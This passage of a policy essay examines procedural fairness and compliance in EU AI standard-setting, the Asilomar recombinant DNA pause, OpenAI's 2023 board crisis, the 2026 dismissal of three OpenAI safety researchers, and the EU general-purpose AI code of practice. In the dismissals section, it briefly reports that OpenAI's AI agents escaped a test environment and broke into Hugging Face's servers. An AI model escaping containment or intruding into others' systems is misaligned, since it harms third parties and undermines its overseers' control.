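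In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments, before the usual public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and national bodies vote. If that vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote that normally follows and publish the standard, with a target of the last quarter of 2026. They would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

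MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the leaders of several of the standards wanted the consensus process back because, they said, giving the drafts to hand-picked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, noted that CEN and CENELEC were relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure. JTC 21's chair then drew up a plan that took the experts' concerns into account in carrying out the decision, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

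Small drafting groups can be fair, since someone has to write the text and the working groups could still comment on it. Postponing the enquiry comments is harder to defend. ISO and IEC also let a committee publish straight after a successful enquiry vote, but only if it makes no technical changes. Under the October decision, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with a real error that an expert had pointed out during the enquiry. That would not meet Resnick's test for even rough consensus. National bodies could vote against a flawed draft, but that would delay everything else in it.

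The case for haste has since weakened. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The first of these dates is about a year after the boards' target. In July 2026 a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities listed the quality management standard as published, but those on risk management, bias, datasets and cybersecurity were still drafts (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). The working group had unanimously agreed on the quality management draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began the meeting that created the shortcut. So the first of these standards to be published came from the ordinary drafting process, although skipping the final vote may have saved some time.

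The pressure for speed goes beyond AI. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would cut the average time for developing European standards from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The changes would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards aren't ready. Earlier that year the Commission told the ombudsman that it wasn't planning any for the AI Act but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The possibility that it will use them gives experts a reason to compromise, much as the EPA's proposal did in the Grand Canyon talks.

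An expert who is overruled in JTC 21 has one hope that an expert overruled in ISO lacks. After the Commission has listed a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it doesn't meet the law's requirements, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the listing. But outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the committee had properly answered an objection. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who said what outside the official minutes. The Commission argues that publishing preparatory documents would harm the two organisations' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records that she asked the Commission to improve transparency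 on 27 November 2026. IETF groups, by contrast, are supposed to take their final decisions on public mailing lists, so outsiders can check whether anyone replied to an objection.

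## Researchers under restraints set by their field or their employer

A company that follows a standard it voted against usually has customers who want it. But a researcher asked to give up an experiment because colleagues think it dangerous often has a reason to refuse, since a rival may run it and get the credit. Biologists faced this choice in the 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms.

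### The pause of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment in 1971 after other scientists objected. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974 to discuss the wider problem. That July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to the DNA of other viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. The pause was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or knew how to contain them.

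This pause is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the rules that followed it, because nobody could punish a scientist who ignored the letter. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan calls the pause the classic example of a true moratorium, as opposed to "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

But many of those who stopped probably shared the worry. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, endorsed the letter's aims "but not necessarily the scope", and stopped his own experiments with new plasmids. He also wanted some restrictions tighter, so he was hardly deferring to people he thought too cautious. Stanley Cohen, who worked on plasmids at Stanford, had more to lose. By one account, Berg turned down Cohen's request to join the group, and Cohen threatened to publish his own letter when he learned that no plasmid specialist had taken part. Berg then invited him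 to sign the group's letter, and he did.

### The vote at Asilomar

The group had also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The organisers had mostly invited people who were doing or planning such research, along with experts on its hazards.

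Panels of specialists drafted rules for different types of experiment. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, refused to sign the report of the panel on animal viruses. He wrote a one-page dissent arguing that the experiments should wait for safer viruses or plasmids to carry the DNA, and the panel presented it alongside its own page. His dissent helped to change the text, and a day later all the panel's members, including Lewis, signed a version closer to his view. James Watson, who had helped to launch the pause, wanted by contrast to end it without the detailed restrictions that the plasmid panel proposed.

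On the last morning the participants received a statement that the organisers had written overnight. Berg, in the chair, wanted a more informal process than voting on each paragraph, but he held votes when participants pressed for them. They agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. As lunch approached, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement, which people had been amending all morning. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, and Fredrickson names Cohen, Watson, Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky.

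Berg and colleagues described the acceptance as nearly unanimous, which is fair as a count, but some of the votes in favour were lukewarm. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, thought that hardly anyone at the meeting had experience with dangerous germs. He voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. No one answered Cohen's objection, so the decision would have failed Resnick's test for rough consensus. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

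### Why the opponents went along

The opponents seem to have kept to these rules and to the fuller guidelines that the NIH issued in June 1976. Some features of the guidelines would have appealed even to a scientist who disliked them. Other biologists had written them, and scientists were used to panels of their peers deciding which research the NIH would fund. The NIH could revise guidelines more easily than Congress could revise a law, and in January 1979 it eased the requirements for *E. coli* experiments, none of which had caused harm. The guidelines also graded experiments by risk, from the least risky, which needed few precautions, to the most risky, which needed airlocks and protective clothing, so most researchers could carry on with some of their work. Peer authorship and easy revision concern how the rules were made and changed, but grading made the rules themselves milder for many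 of the people they covered.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists followed the recombinant DNA guidelines out of professional obligation and for fear of losing NIH funding. That fear was realistic, since the government withheld $162,283 after a UCLA researcher tried recombinant DNA on patients in Israel and Italy in 1980 without permission from the university or the NIH (*UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340*, Departmental Appeals Board, 1982).

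Another fear was that outsiders would take over. The lawyer Alexander Capron, who spoke at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) that the legal experts had warned the scientists that if they did not act, less sympathetic people would step in. Another lawyer described the lawsuits the scientists might face and suggested that the secretary of labor might get authority over their experiments. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) attributes the vote to participants' fear of harsher federal regulation. If so, they had much the same motive as the two sides in the Grand Canyon talks.

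Compliance was less reliable where researchers were racing each other. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified while trying to clone the rat insulin gene. The laboratory eventually destroyed the clones and reported success with a certified plasmid. Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent and says the team discovered it on 1 March. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, dates the discovery to 4 February and says the scientists kept working with the clones. Yi also cites an observer of another UCSF laboratory who found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among its young scientists.

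Genentech, a new company that wanted to make human insulin, found a legal way round the strictest requirements. The guidelines mainly covered natural genes from animals and viruses, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial gene.

Sources disagree about whether other companies complied voluntarily. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that even firms without NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily. But the National Library of Medicine reports that federal agencies used their regulatory powers to make the few private laboratories comply. The companies' compliance is therefore weak evidence that they respected the procedure used to make the guidelines.

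### People who were not invited

The people who had a say at Asilomar were mainly those who wanted to do the experiments. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, argued in an open letter to the meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique alone. The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had more say, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter. The organisers considered inviting one of its signers, Ethan Signer of MIT, who wanted to talk about eugenics and the control of research, but did not invite him. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by setting aside human genetic engineering and military uses. Cobb notes that nobody came from China or the Global South.

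Most participants also did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, naming Cohen and his collaborator Herbert Boyer as inventors. Cobb thinks the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a scheme to get rich if the news had come out. The procedure may therefore have seemed fair partly because participants did not know a fact they would have considered relevant.

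The narrowness did help the meeting finish in four days. Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who criticised the choice of participants and the handling of dissent, admitted that the issues might have got out of control in a more open process.

Some of the people who had been excluded got a hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. In 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council suspended the research for three months. The council appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board recommended stricter rules than the NIH's, and in 1977 the council adopted them and banned the most dangerous class of experiment. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that many local biologists felt severely handicapped. David Baltimore complained to MIT's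 provost that Cambridge had forbidden work the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to look for lab space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready.

The Cambridge procedure was more inclusive than Asilomar's, and the scientists liked the result less. That fits the Swedish finding that outcomes matter more than procedures, although the scientists had also lost control of the process. They complied with a law that the city could enforce. The federal system also became somewhat more open after the health secretary asked the NIH in 1978 to add lay members to its committee. Donald Fredrickson, the agency's director, feared they would not understand the science but later decided they had eased political tensions.

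Biotechnology companies came to prefer Cambridge's strict rules to having none. In 1980 Biogen's finance chief said that Cambridge was stricter than other places but had already been through its public fight over the rules, while the surrounding towns were unpredictable. Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring but refused to let the city reconsider its permit every year, and the council agreed to an annual inspection instead. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, met angry residents in Somerville and Boston before it moved to Cambridge in 1982. These companies wanted stable rules for commercial reasons, but the public fight had produced that stability. An open procedure can therefore win compliance even from companies that do not care whether it was fair.

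Writers marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 disagreed about whether it is a model to follow. Imperiale and Casadevall call it a remarkable success. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, grants that self-regulation may win public acquiescence in the short run but argues that it has bred distrust. Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that Asilomar may have made it harder for scientists to consider public concerns around the world, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). Both views can be right, because Asilomar could persuade biologists to follow a rule without earning them the trust of people outside the field.

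### Bird flu and edited babies

Flu researchers later imposed a pause on themselves. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including both team leaders, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They thought the research was valuable and safe enough to continue, but they wanted to give governments and the public time to discuss it. The pause lasted a year. The researchers had written the rule and could end it, and they did so in January 2013 while critics still objected. The episode shows that a small group will hold back for a time to protect its field's reputation, but it is weak evidence of whether the same people would have obeyed a pause that their critics had designed.

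In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, without waiting for researchers to agree. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The NIH initially halted 21 projects and later allowed 10 to resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for risky proposals. Many of the affected scientists objected, but most could not have continued without the money, so their compliance is poor evidence that they accepted the rule. The exemptions let some of them argue that the rule should not cover their work.

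Control through funding also leaves out anyone who can pay for the work another way. Cook-Deegan gives the example of in vitro fertilisation research, which private clinics and donors kept going after federal funding stopped. The government lost its most direct means of influencing or even monitoring that research.

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke a norm that had almost no enforcement behind it. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of a 2015 international summit had called it irresponsible to edit embryos for birth before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui published his own ethical principles and argued that a 2017 report from the US National Academies left room for such work, but he did not openly reject the norm. On Hurd's account,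 such an excuse suggests that the person making it still recognises the rule. But He Jiankui also worked in secret and used forged ethics documents, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans to edit embryos for birth. Some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly, and the field had no obvious place to report him. The summit's condition of broad agreement was also vague enough for a determined scientist to claim he had met it. Almost everyone else who could have edited embryos for birth seems to have held back, though few had much to gain by going ahead.

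### OpenAI's board and its staff in 2023

An employer, unlike a scientific field, can dismiss a researcher who breaks its rules, but employees can also leave together. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the staff no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

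OpenAI's old board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but its procedure had gaps. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. According to the company's summary, the directors acted within their discretion but moved quickly, did not warn important stakeholders, did not investigate fully and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. The staff had no reasons they could assess and could contest the decision only by threatening to leave.

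The directors had some grounds for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, a board member and OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct and kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions. That fear could justify acting without notice, but it does not explain why the board told the staff so little afterwards.

Even so, the poor procedure was only one possible cause of the revolt. Employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal endangered it. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so threatening to leave carried little risk. Many employees admired Altman, and some may have signed because their colleagues did. A detailed explanation of the removal might have divided the employees, since even Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter, but it would probably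 have persuaded fewer of those who stood to lose a lot of money.

WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the episode is an imperfect guide to how staff react to a safety decision. But a board with full authority to halt a dangerous release could likewise have to back down if most of the staff were ready to leave.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

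On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers for violating its protocols. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), published by ABC News.

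OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied firing the three over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not specify what they had done. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

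According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce that rule more eagerly against people who embarrass it. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the researchers sent, what the policy allowed and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar messages from others.

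The three also claimed that the company's statements about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. Their letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), described former colleagues as "afraid to speak". They may well have heard this from those colleagues, but they have an interest in making the claim, as OpenAI has in denying it. An outside body could test it by surveying the safety staff anonymously. The claim is plausible even if the dismissals were justified, because staff who cannot tell which message was unacceptable may stop sending any that might be.

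### What a dissenting employee could reasonably ask for

Suppose an evaluator clears a lab's new model and the managers decide to release it, but a staff researcher still thinks six weeks of testing was too short. The managers could give the researcher reasons specific enough to check, such as the rate of dangerous answers they are prepared to accept. Trade secrets are a poor excuse for vagueness, because the researcher already works with the model.

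The researcher could also ask for a hearing before the decision, with someone who has the power to delay the release. Judging by the Swedish classroom results, a hearing is unlikely to win the researcher over. It is useful mainly because the researcher may know something that should change the decision. The lab could also follow the Asilomar panel's example by attaching the researcher's written dissent to the recommendation that goes to the board.

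Neither step would be enough for a researcher who believes the model could kill people and the managers care mostly about revenue. That researcher needs somebody outside the company to tell. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. Some states now protect certain whistleblowers by law, but much of what a safety researcher wants to discuss with an outsider is not yet a violation or an emergency.

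Companies have good reasons to limit such conversations, since an account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the attack. But the limits have to be clear in advance. Korbak's dispute was about contact with an evaluator that OpenAI had chosen, so approving the evaluator did not prevent a conflict. A lab could write down who may talk to the evaluator and which details they must leave out, and let someone other than the researcher's managers judge an alleged breach. A researcher who has shown the evidence to a competent outsider may also find it easier to let a release go ahead, because stopping it no longer depends on the researcher alone.

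### Whom AI researchers trust to set the rules

Recent surveys suggest that many AI researchers have little trust in governments or companies. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, published in April 2025, 53 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Even so, 56 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

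In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest, and included scientific bodies, which Pew had not offered as an option. The researchers put the most trust in scientific and international organisations, less in most Western technology companies and little in national militaries. If they still have this preference, rules drafted by a scientific body would start with more goodwill among researchers than rules from Congress or their own employers. The biologists at Asilomar had similar goodwill, but the NIH could also withhold money from anyone who ignored their rules.

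## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

In 2024 the European Union appointed independent experts, many of them scientists, to draft a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and power products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Thirteen experts wrote the code after consulting about 1,000 participants. Most of the large American labs signed it, including several that had attacked earlier drafts. Their signatures don't show that a fair procedure won them over, because labs that signed were promised an easier time with the regulator, and many participants thought the procedure was unfair.

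### What a signature changes

The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it signs the code of practice. These companies must document their models and have a policy for obeying copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source developers. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", mainly the most advanced ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties broadly, and the code gives the details. According to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, the code has 40 measures in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

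The code gives companies a ready-made way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these companies, tells signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that refuses to sign must report what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and they can reconsider whether to sign if the text changes.

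A lab can therefore decline to sign the code without breaking the law or leaving Europe, so a signature seems to be better evidence of acceptance than obeying a statute would be. Refusing to sign is also less serious than it sounds, because the lab must still do everything the Act requires.

### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened the process with an online plenary on 30 September. It appointed the 13 experts to chair four working groups, whose members could comment in meetings or in writing. Sources differ on how many took part. The Commission usually gives about 1,000, Marcelin and Apraxine mention nearly 1,400 in the first round, and campaigners who looked into the process counted nearly 400 approved organisations.

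Companies that make the models also had their own workshops with the chairs, beginning on 23 October. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The European Commission promised to share high-level minutes with everyone in the plenary.

The experts published a first draft in November and received 354 written submissions on it. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The Act required a finished code by 2 May, but the experts missed that deadline. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, just over three weeks before companies' duties under the Act began on 2 August. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, then declared the code adequate.

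Nobody outside those two bodies could approve or block the text. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, the participants had some process control but no decision control. But a voluntary code is of little use if the main companies reject it, so the labs had leverage that a writers' union did not. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, whose *Coded for Privileged Access* is the most detailed account of the complaints.

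### Who could talk to the drafters

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published that investigation in April 2025, using interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. They reported that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, made up nearly half of those invited to the model makers' workshops. About 350 other organisations could attend only the larger meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on one another's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. The organisations could not unmute themselves, and they sometimes had to apply for a slot to discuss a document they had not yet seen. According to the groups' sources, the AI Office never circulated the minutes it had promised.

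Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names that appeared on her screen and looked them up to see who might be an ally. Her organisation complained privately to the responsible commissioner about a "rushed procedure", and its *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Reporters Without Borders withdrew. Other groups stayed because they feared the code would be even weaker without them.

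Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own account of the drafting, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which describes separate workshops for the model makers and explains that they are the code's "main addressees".

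The explanation is a better defence than the denial, because the drafters had reason to question the companies more closely than anyone else. The companies know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures. Marmor's distinction between deliberation and decision implies that closer questioning need not give the companies more say over the result. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. Neither argument excuses withholding the minutes, because without them a writers' group could not answer what the companies had told the chairs about copyright.

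Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop too. The European Commission said in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs planned one, along with further meetings for businesses that build on the models. By then the model makers were about to have their fourth round of workshops. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the drafters told her group that only minor changes were still possible. The work-target experiment found that even a hearing that comes too late can make a procedure seem fairer, but the students in it had not spent months asking to be heard earlier.

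Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, also complained at the end of June that the Commission had shown the latest version of the text only to a few leading American companies. They were well placed to know but hardly neutral, since Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year and Amin Oueslati worked for a group that wanted a strong code. If they were right, the process began with 1,000 participants, but by the end the Commission was consulting only the companies whose signatures it wanted.

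### The complaints to the Ombudsman

The AI Office had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to help run the process. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. In June 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission should have rejected the consultancies because of their commercial interests, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

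Insiders told the campaigners that the contractors organised meetings, collected questions and summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone summarising several hundred submissions can make an objection look weaker than it is, but the campaigners gave no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management they consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

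The complaint seems to have produced no published finding. In May 2026 the Ombudsman described three continuing inquiries that involved AI, and none of them was about the consultancies (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*).

One of the three concerns the code. A member of the European Parliament noticed that the Act requires companies to keep information about the energy their models use, while the code seems to excuse them from this in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could judge only whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain that position.

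If the Commission is right, someone who finds a mistake in a measure has nobody to appeal to until the next revision. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years. This only weakly meets Daniels and Sabin's requirement that people be able to challenge a decision and get it changed, and it affects a lab with a sound technical objection as much as a campaigner.

### What the companies complained about

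The companies also complained about the process. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, said that civil society members led the working groups, although the AI Office had appointed experts as the chairs. Google and Corporate Europe Observatory could each find evidence that their own side was at a disadvantage, because Google counted participants while Corporate Europe Observatory counted meetings with the chairs.

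Most of the industry's objections concerned the code's content. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Microsoft and Google also argued to member states that the requirements went beyond the Act. Companies and European chief executives wanted more time, and the US government wrote to the Commission opposing the code. The Commission would not postpone the Act's deadlines but was willing to discuss when the code should take effect, and suggested the end of 2025.

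The code changed in the companies' favour between drafts. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every lab with an advanced model had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. On copyright, a duty to carry out "due diligence" on datasets from other sources became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. A ban on using models to infringe copyright became a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringement.

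The sequence doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, because the experts could have reached the same view from other comments. The Commission attributed the third draft's improvements to feedback on the second. The two sides agree that participants' comments changed the text, but disagree about whether the drafters were persuaded by good arguments or gave in to the companies that could refuse to sign.

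Some disputes would have remained under any procedure. The final code commits signatories to obey robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs should not copy from a website. Rights-holders objected that it gives them too few options, but they had not agreed on a replacement, for which one researcher counted six candidates. Marcelin and Apraxine describe a mixed reaction to the final version. Some technology companies still thought it went beyond the Act, while others welcomed the changes. Civil society groups saw improvements but were dissatisfied.

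### Who signed and what they objected to

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French lab Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Apple and Hugging Face also had seats at the model makers' workshops but are not on the list. Leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot are not on it either.

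Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes him as saying that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Both objections are to the code's content, and his statement did not accuse the experts of ignoring Meta. The company had been in the workshops that campaigners wanted to join, but this access evidently did not make up for a text it disliked.

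Meta may have decided not to sign the code before the final text existed. Nemitz and Oueslati say that Meta announced in February that it would not sign, and they take this as a sign of support for the Trump administration's campaign against European digital rules. But Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta threatened not to sign unless the code changed significantly. The day after publication, Meta still said it wanted to study the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. That fits a bargaining position better than a settled decision, although a company that had already decided might say the same out of politeness.

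xAI signed only one of the code's three chapters, the one on safety. A general objection to the procedure would not explain that choice, because the same AI Office ran the same plenary for all three and published them on the same day. The procedure did differ slightly between chapters, since different working groups wrote them and the copyright talks were the most bitter. Still, the simplest explanation is that xAI found the safety measures tolerable but not those in the other two chapters.

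Google came closest to signing despite disagreement. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said that the final version was better than the first but that it was still concerned the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe. The dangers it named were departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Its only remark about procedure was to give thanks for the chance to submit comments.

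Six months earlier, Google had complained about that procedure, and its blog post isn't enough to show why it later offered thanks. Its opinion may have improved because it liked the later drafts better, as students thought better of a process that gave them what they wanted. It may also have been listened to more in the last months, if it was one of the companies that saw the text early. Or the thanks may have been just politeness in a public announcement.

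Microsoft came closest to giving a procedural reason. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign and that it welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduced his remarks. This was presumably the same access that campaigners thought unfair. The AI Office could hardly have given both sides more of what they wanted, because keeping others out of its talks with the companies made those talks more valuable to Microsoft and less valuable to everyone else.

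Agence Europe reported that OpenAI was still examining the code the day after it was published. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then said it planned to sign and described the code as a practical way to meet European rules and expand in the region, which is a business reason. Anthropic may not have disagreed with the code at all, given its support for stricter rules in Massachusetts.

### Whether the procedure persuaded the signatories

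Google meets the first condition for attributing its acceptance to the procedure, because it still objected to part of the code's content when it signed. It partly meets the second. Meta's refusal showed that a large company could stay out, but staying out had disadvantages, and nobody outside Google knows how serious the company thought they were.

Cost could decide whether a lab signs the code. Suppose, hypothetically, that the code's measures would cost a lab €4 million a year more than the safeguards it would choose for itself. If proving to the AI Office that its own safeguards are good enough would cost €5 million a year in lawyers, extra evaluations and staff time, the lab would save €1 million a year by signing. It would sign even if it thought the consultation had been a sham. A lab that expected to spend only €2 million a year on its own proof would refuse, even if it had been happy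 with the consultation.

The case for the procedure fails on the third condition. If Commission officials had written the same 40 measures alone and offered signatories the same lighter scrutiny, Google and OpenAI would have had nearly the same reasons to sign. They might have trusted the text less, since officials working alone could have asked for technically impossible things, but that is again a worry about content. Drafting by experts probably helped produce a text the labs could accept, but nothing in the labs' statements suggests that they signed because they thought the experts were entitled to decide.

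The lighter scrutiny does not fully explain which companies signed, since the Commission offered it to Meta as well. Meta may have expected the copyright measures to be more burdensome, or cared more about opposing European regulation in public. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that companies also face pressure to sign because an American court might treat ignoring the code as evidence of negligence if a model causes harm. They state this too confidently for an untested argument, but a company with a cautious legal department could sign for that reason alone.

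The Commission can also approve the code by a formal act that gives it "general validity" throughout the EU, unless a large enough majority of member states objects. The code would then be the official standard for every company, including those that had refused to sign. That possibility gave companies another reason to sign a version they had helped to soften.

Signing in July 2025 also carried fairly little risk. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for another year, and it told signatories that it would assume good faith if they did not carry out every measure at once. Signing on those terms shows that a company preferred the code as a way of dealing with the regulator, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if a measure became burdensome.

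### Meta and the labelling code

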